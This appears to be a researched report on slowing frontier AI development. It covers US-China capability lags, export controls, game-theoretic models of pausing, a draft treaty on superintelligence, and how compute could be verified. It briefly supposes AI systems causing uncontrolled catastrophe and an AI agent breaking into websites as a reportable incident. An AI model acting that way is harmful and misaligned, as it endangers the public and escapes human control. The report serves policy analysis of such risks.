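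| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Use of personal data for training |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |

The delays ranged from about four to 18 months. In 2024 Meta also withheld its image-reading Llama models from European developers, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation. European customers had to wait and the companies lost some revenue, but development elsewhere continued as before.

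None of the three launches is a test of the AI Act, because the legal concerns arose mostly from older privacy and competition laws. A company that dislikes a law also has reason to blame it for delays with other causes. Still, the examples show that companies will delay launching in a large, rich market for over a year, if not forever.

### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The EU has since delayed part of the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July. The duties for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

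When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready and that many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that rigid rules were holding back European companies, especially start-ups. More than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause a few months earlier.

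Competition with other countries was therefore one of several reasons for the postponement. The unfinished standards were an obstacle, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard that is still being written. The postponement also provides little evidence about limits on frontier developers, because their duties as makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and remain in force.

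### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei argued in January 2026 that the United States couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he thought the country could slow down without China's cooperation, but by no more than its lead over China.

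People often confuse two lags. The national lag is how far China's best models trail America's. The open-weight lag is how far the best downloadable models from any country trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The two overlap because China releases so many of its best models openly. But a strong American open-weight model would shorten the open-weight lag without helping China catch up, and a closed Chinese model could help China catch up without shortening the open-weight lag.

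Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used 16 sets of tests to estimate the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with closed models on cyberattack skills alone.

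| Source | What it measures | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | National | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | National | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| 80,000 Hours | National | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Open-weight, cyber only | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the measures disagree

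The estimated gap between American and Chinese models depends most on the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78 percent. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on, although CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer.

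Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of 6 percent in June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These figures don't convert into months, because models' scores bunch together as they approach full marks on a test, even if one model is much more capable. For a similar reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the same set of tests to measure several generations of models.

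The same index can give two estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at 8 points. It also estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag averages four. Progress comes in jumps because companies release models every few weeks or months. When a much better closed model comes out, the gap in points widens at once, though closed models may have passed the open model's level only recently. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can measure the lag from the next model above, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them.

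The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Government testers found it much weaker at hacking. It never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded in about 20 of 41, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

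All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that American developers may be further ahead than the comparisons show, but Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

### How much delay the lead could buy

Suppose the United States and China now progress at the same speed and China is 6.5 months behind. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up in 6.5 months. If they continued at half speed, China would catch up in 13 months, during which they would make 6.5 months of progress at their current speed. In both cases, the United States gains 6.5 months for safety work before it loses its lead.

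*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much different waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that can fully automate AI research, and the second is one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The percentages compare each delay with a 6.5-month lead.

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second milestone |
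|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 2 weeks (7%) | 4 weeks (14%) |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for Congress) | 2 months (31%) | 3.5 to 5 months (54 to 77%) |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. They assume that the longer rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, the longer wait fits within the lead. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

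The calculation assumes that China would keep its present speed if America slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that part of China's progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, theft and especially distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

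Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours. If distillation explains most of the difference between that estimate and the actual gap, Chinese developers could quite quickly catch up with American developers who paused. They would then have no better models to copy, so the United States might have closer to 13 months before China overtook it. The effect would also depend on the form of the limit, because a developer that keeps its best model to itself gives foreign rivals less to copy. Anthropic's hold on new releases may help protect the American lead this way, though its customers go without the new models.

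### Whether chip controls can widen the lead

Amodei wants to make more room for a slowdown by restricting China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and by better protecting model weights from theft. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Export controls can limit Chinese developers because China depends heavily on American hardware. The Decoder cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of next year. Chinese companies rent much of that American computing power. US law stops Nvidia from selling them its best chips but allows them to use the same chips in data centres abroad, as ByteDance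 does in Norway. This is leakage from the export controls themselves. Enforcement can reduce leakage, since Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began to require export permits.

The controls reduce Nvidia's sales and leave Chinese developers with less computing power. Nvidia's loss may be small at the moment, because American cloud companies can't get enough chips and would buy many of those that don't go to China.

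Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation are unlikely to quickly add a year or two to the lead over Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as these measures take effect, which is at most 2.5 months more than the 6.5-month estimate.

### Whether the controls put cooperation out of reach

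Critics say that pairing a slowdown with chip controls means asking China to cooperate with a plan to hold it back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called Amodei's position contradictory in an interview with the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the interview in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The blogger Alberto quotes the Global Times as calling the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The Korea Times reports that Chinese officials have their own worries about AI's dangers, so opposing this plan doesn't mean being indifferent to risk.

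A game-theoretic paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute gives the objection a formal basis, with one scenario in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Aditya Sinha explains in The New Indian Express that the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that a shortage of chips doesn't have this effect. Sinha criticizes Amodei's September essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing.

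In the invented example with three developers, export controls could instead give C a reason to slow down. C gets 12 by racing while A and B slow down, and 9 by joining them. If controls reduced what C could take from each rival from 2 to less than 0.5, C would do better to join them. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit. Amodei rules this out in the November essay by asking Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

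That makes the objection harder to answer, because a mutual speed limit would tend to preserve whatever gap existed when it began, and a wider American lead would make the limit less attractive to China. But controls haven't prevented all cooperation. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, although it requires neither side to slow down. It is also unclear how much goodwill the United States could gain by allowing chip sales. When it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

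The Trump administration has resisted both parts of Amodei's plan. Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Yet the administration also loosened the chip rules. David Sacks pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was the administration's AI adviser, although he estimated America's lead at only six to nine months and said every month counted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that such sales keep Chinese developers using American technology.

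The AI Futures Project would start with diplomacy. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate a slowdown covering both countries. American developers would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead could last. The risk is that a pause shrinks the American lead from the first day. If negotiations failed after six months, almost none of it might be left.

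Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that a longer lead over China would persuade the US government to slow down. People she met in Washington wanted tighter export controls first, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that these people keep finding new reasons for alarm, such as China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's but can't make up for missing chips. If she is right, export controls will give the US time to slow down only if the government decides in advance how large a lead it needs.

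## What would bind every developer in every country?

An industrywide limit is enforceable only if enough countries join that no developer can carry on outside it, inspectors can detect breaches, and a country would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Governments could already keep track of most of the chips used for training, if they let inspectors in. They would find it much harder to check who is doing research or how fast AI is improving itself. The United States and China, which would have to lead any such agreement, have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents.

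### Why countries stay outside

No world government exists to force a country to sign a treaty or stay in one. A lasting agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how large such agreements can get.

A simple version of his theory has ten identical countries that each decide how much to cut pollution. Every unit cut is worth 1 to each country. The country making the cuts pays half the square of the number of units, so one unit costs 0.5, three cost 4.5 and ten cost 50. A country acting alone stops at one unit. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so three members cut three units each and ten members cut ten each.

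| Number of members | Each member ends up with | Each outsider ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A group of four breaks up because a member gets 14 by staying but would get 15.5 by leaving and letting the other three do the work. A group of three holds because a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. The limit would still be three with 150 countries. With ten countries, an agreement among three achieves only about 12 percent of what full cooperation would. Barrett found that larger agreements can hold under other assumptions, but mostly when full cooperation would be little better than none, so countries are least likely to join when they have the most to gain together.

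An agreement among three countries is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because nearly all frontier AI developers are in two countries. But a country that ignores an AI treaty could eventually reach the level at which the members stopped, whereas a small country that ignores a climate treaty adds little to the world's emissions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China paused, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years.

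In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed making it expensive for countries to stay out of a climate agreement. Members of his club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his economic model of 15 regions, no agreement requiring more than minimal emissions cuts was stable without tariffs. A tariff of a few percent was enough to bring nearly every region into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 percent tariff wasn't enough to sustain a broad club.

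An AI club could sell advanced chips only to its members. This might work better than a tariff, because it would make outsiders less able to build frontier models as well as making them poorer. But a pause in AI development would cost a country far more than a duty to report accidents, so going by Nordhaus's results, a club that required a pause would need a much heavier penalty for staying out. Neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to join, so both would have to want the limit.

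### When two rivals would both choose to pause

Whether they could both want it is the subject of the paper behind Sinha's criticism of Amodei's chip controls. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- The *capability gap* is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
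- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The *cost of losing control* is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. It can be much greater than 1, and it falls on both countries.
- *Technological uncertainty* is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a country's chance of winning.

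A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. Pausing avoids this risk but gives the rival a better chance of winning. Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it.

The paper's formulas show how much each country must fear a loss of control before it will pause. The table covers the case where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale).

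| Outcome | Cost of losing control, if the countries are level | Cost of losing control, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Leader pauses, follower races | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments put the cost at 3. If they are level, they can agree to pause provided they trust each other. If one is well ahead, it pauses anyway, but the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which it considers worth the added danger. If both put the cost at 5 and one is well ahead, the leader still pauses and the follower is too afraid to race, so they don't need to trust each other. Chip controls that widen the American lead could therefore help or hurt an agreement, depending on how frightened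 China's leaders are.

Reducing the winner's advantage can stop the follower, as fear can. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower in the second column pauses once the cost exceeds 2.2, so a cost of 3 is enough. A credible promise to share the gains from AI could reduce the advantage in this way. As Sinha points out in The New Indian Express, Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies the highest possible winner's advantage, which leaves the least room for agreement.

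Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. The 15 percent risk is their own judgement, based on surveys of researchers.

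China's intentions are also in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Any agreement would require the Chinese government to restrain such company ambitions, even though they are not government policy.

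### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until it can be made safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that other powerful countries might join later.

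The treaty would sort training runs by the amount of compute they use. At the chip prices and speeds assumed earlier for start-ups, the thresholds correspond to fairly small sums:

| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOPs | No approval or monitoring | Under $14,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs | Approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOPs | Banned | Over $1.4 million |

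The ban would start at about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's best models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because training methods improve every year, so the same compute produces a more capable model.

Inspectors would enforce the thresholds by controlling the chips. Governments would first find existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the table's assumptions, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the banned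 level but only 18 days to pass the lower threshold, so small runs that require approval could easily go unnoticed.

A limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOPs to train today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI models more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. They would exempt specialised work, such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

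A country that broke the treaty, or refused to join and pursued superintelligence, would face diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions, visa bans and the loss of its chip supply. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, which could include sabotage or military force. To deter a country, the penalties would have to outweigh what it expected to gain. In the invented example with three developers, a fine of 2 was too small to stop anyone from racing. But a government that believed superintelligence would give it control of the world might accept almost any sanction.

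### What inspectors could check

The parts of AI development that take up space and electricity are the easiest to verify:

| What a limit might restrict | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Records from the few companies that make them | Smuggling after the sale |
| Large data centres | Power use, supply records, inspections | Chips already sold, in unknown places |
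| What the chips are doing | Continuous physical access to them | Needs each country to admit inspectors |
| Research on better methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Leaves little physical trace |
| Speed of self-improvement | Access to a developer's staff and records | No agreed way to measure it |

Inspectors need physical access because the alternatives aren't ready. In principle, a chip could report securely whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues described this technology in 2025 as at an early stage, and an owner who hides a chip could refuse to install the necessary software. They also don't think governments can rely on countries to declare their own chips, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

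Research is harder to monitor, but few people can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies could track what many of them work on. Inspectors could also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research. A few people working quietly on a new idea would be hard to find with either approach.

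AI improving itself is the hardest activity to observe from outside. Sinha says that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. He notes that the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect from a distance.

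Even evaluators inside a company struggle to measure how fast it is progressing. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, yet its estimate of the company's speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a treaty capped the speed-up at 2 times, that estimate couldn't settle whether Anthropic had complied. A waiting period before a new model could be used for research would be easier to check, since inspectors could compare the date training ended with records of who used the model and for what. But they would still have to work inside the company, and neither the US nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors in its most advanced laboratories.

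### How quickly a breach must come to light

Inspectors must also find a breach while the other side can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that have both paused, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances quickly at first by copying what the leader has already done, then slows as less remains to copy. It catches up after 12 months. Gan calls the time the leader has to notice and restart the response window.

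He gives each country four possible payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 when the other side finds out too late, and 1.0 when the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because its average payoff then falls to 2.5, the same as for complying. Inspection can therefore deter a government even if it is far from perfect. But at that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges the odds, has a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time.

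The window gets shorter during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a cheat can close the same gap in less time, and inspectors have to look harder to have the same chance of catching it. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is the difference between pausing together (2.5) and racing together (1.0). By Gan's formulas, the cost rises past that limit within two years:

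| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to draw level | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if the follower matches the leader's safety research. Without that matching, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement from 18.9 to 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the two countries can't sustain a pause at all. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. It would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or some other way to keep the agreement worthwhile for that long.

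One way would be to stop adding chips, since growth in compute shortens the window in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues would instead let chip production continue under supervision. They acknowledge that a country with many chips could break out of the treaty quickly, and that destroying the chips and the factories might extend the time this would take to a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and because it would be harder to win support for a harsher treaty.

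A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement therefore becomes harder to sustain as China acquires more chips, which gives the United States some reason to keep its export controls while it negotiates.

Gan invented his payoffs, and he says there is no evidence of how much governments value survival or control. He also assumes that briefly overtaking the other country amounts to a decisive victory. In his example, a follower that cheats at the start of a three-year pause gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. In that case, cheating is a serious threat only if a country can use its temporary lead, for example to launch an attack.

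The benefit of pausing also depends on assumptions about what happens after the first country finishes. If that country can end the danger everywhere, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the second country keeps developing until it finishes too, the probability after the same pause is 79 percent. A pause followed by a return to racing could therefore achieve very little unless the countries also agree on how to restart.

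### Amodei's levels of agreement with China

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China. According to Sinha, they range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and the third level is a mutual speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei would pursue them only "to the extent this is possible". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants any agreement to address the risk that one side secretly breaks it.

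The ban on biological weapons should be the easiest to agree on, because both governments want to keep such weapons away from terrorists, but it would be hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missile silos, but nobody can measure AI self-improvement from outside. A full pause would be harder to negotiate than a speed limit because both countries would give up much more, but it might be easier to verify. Inspectors would need to find only one large training run to prove a breach, and wouldn't have to decide whether progress had been too fast.

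In his November essay, Amodei focuses on American law and says little about international coordination. He suggests that AI's risks can become very small "with the right choices". Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time, because reducing the risks that far would take years and the US lead is only months. He would try to negotiate two deals, Plan A and the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

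ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes, more optimistically, that the United States may not need an agreement with Beijing to regulate its own companies. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, for instance, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap between them might not change much.

Gan's model partly supports this view, because in it a leader with a six-month lead can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. But the two sides mostly address different questions. ChinaTalk's argument is about whether the United States can slow down and stay ahead, while Lifland asks whether it can slow down for long enough to make superintelligence safe. American law might suffice if a year is long enough for that, but if it takes a decade, only an agreement with China could provide the time.

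A domestic limit could even make the world less safe. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk that lowers the American developers' own chance of causing a catastrophe. But the ceiling also slows them late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, giving a competitor that is racing to catch up time to reach the same level with less safety research. In his example, total risk rises. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this problem.

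### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI during Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither government's announcement contains a limit on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two announcements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

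InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China AI incident channel, and that nobody has specified which incidents would justify a warning or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

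Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it would have nothing to pass on. California and New York already require this of frontier developers, but the White House has no comparable federal law to rely on.

By November the two countries were setting up the direct channel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, because two governments can't agree on a threshold for a model's abilities if they disagree about how to measure them.

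Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still considers the dialogue useful for building confidence. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the dialogue could help if the two countries are in the Trust outcome, where each would pause if it believed the other would. It would do little in Preemption, where both prefer to race whatever they believe the other will do.

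### The costs of enforcement

The powers needed to enforce a worldwide limit could also help a government control its own people. It would know where every large group of chips was, approve training runs and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse these powers, and propose defining the powers narrowly and putting them under the control of several countries. They argue that the alternative is worse, because those who built a superintelligence that obeyed them, perhaps between one and ten people, could gain unrivalled power.

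Their comparison depends on how soon someone would otherwise build superintelligence. If superintelligence is close, the treaty prevents a greater concentration of power than it creates. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the treaty's surveillance for years and get much less in return. The treaty would also let two governments, one of them a one-party state, make the most important decisions.

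Inspection also carries a military risk. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance also reveals its weaknesses. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a banned model may also learn how it works and how to attack it. Gan counts only the money and staff that monitoring takes, so this risk could make an agreement fail earlier than his model predicts.

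Countries without frontier developers would give up less than the United States or China, but they would have less say. A university in Brazil or Kenya that wanted more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility, although no developer in either country is close to superintelligence. A country that refused could lose access to chips altogether. Sinha worries that Amodei's measures to slow China would also slow every other country trying to catch up, including India. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses, which would compensate some of them.

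These countries would also gain from a limit that worked, since an AI disaster would spread beyond the country that caused it. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in AI. Under its proposal, the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks would have a central role in setting the standards, and a body that no single coalition controls would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be fairer to countries without frontier developers than a council of two, but Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly.

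## Where does competition go once everyone is limited?

An industrywide limit stops developers from competing in one way but leaves them with money, staff and chips to compete in others. It also rarely affects them equally, since the same rule can erase one company's lead and lengthen another's. International agreements have had similar effects on navies, banks and chemical companies.

### How the same rule can help the leader or the follower

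Suppose one unit of capability is a month's progress at full speed. The leader is at 24 and the follower is at 20, so the leader is four months ahead. The table shows where different rules would put them after eight months.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 32 | 28 | 4 months |
| Ceiling at 24 for both | 24 | 24 | None |
| Half speed for both | 28 | 24 | 8 months |
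| Half speed for the leader only | 28 | 28 | None |

Under the ceiling, the follower catches up after four months. If both move at half speed, the gap stays at four units, but the follower needs eight months to cover that distance. If a model at level 24 can do a job that weaker models can't, the leader is the only one selling that ability for eight months instead of four, though it waits twice as long for its next advance. If only the leader slows down, the follower gains half a unit a month and catches up after eight months.

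The leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer an equal slowdown, and the follower to prefer a ceiling, even if both are equally worried about safety. Pachocki's common thresholds would work like a series of ceilings, each giving followers time to catch up. A waiting period for every new model is closer to an equal slowdown.

The choice matters even more to a newcomer at level 10. With a ceiling of 24, the newcomer would reach it in 14 months. If everyone had to develop at half speed, the newcomer would need 28 months to reach level 24, and the leader would be at 38 by then. If the slowdown applied only above level 20, the newcomer could develop at full speed for ten months, which would narrow its gap with the leader from 14 units to nine.

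A mandatory safety test can help either the leading developer or the one following it. Suppose each must pass a test at level 25 before going further, and the leader reaches that level after one month and the follower after five. If both need three months of safety work to pass, the leader moves on in month 4 and the follower in month 8, still four months apart. If the leader publishes its solution and the follower can copy it in one month, the gap falls to two months. But if the leader's large safety team needs only one month and the follower needs six, the gap grows to nine. The test helps whichever developer needs less time to pass it, so a regulator can influence the race by deciding whether the leader must share its safety methods.

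### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battleships to keep up with one another. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

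US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 ships totalling 846,000 tons if Britain gave up 23 ships and Japan 25, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). These figures included unfinished ships and, in Japan's case, ships not yet started. The United States eventually gave up 771,000 tons. Navies lost ships and shipyards lost orders, but taxpayers saved money. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, calls the wish to save money a principal reason for the conference. The United States could have afforded to continue the arms race, but Japan, and even Britain, could not.

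The country best able to win the race therefore gave up the most tonnage. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about warships, argues that Japan got far more tonnage than its economy could have supported in an all-out race. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the lower ratio.

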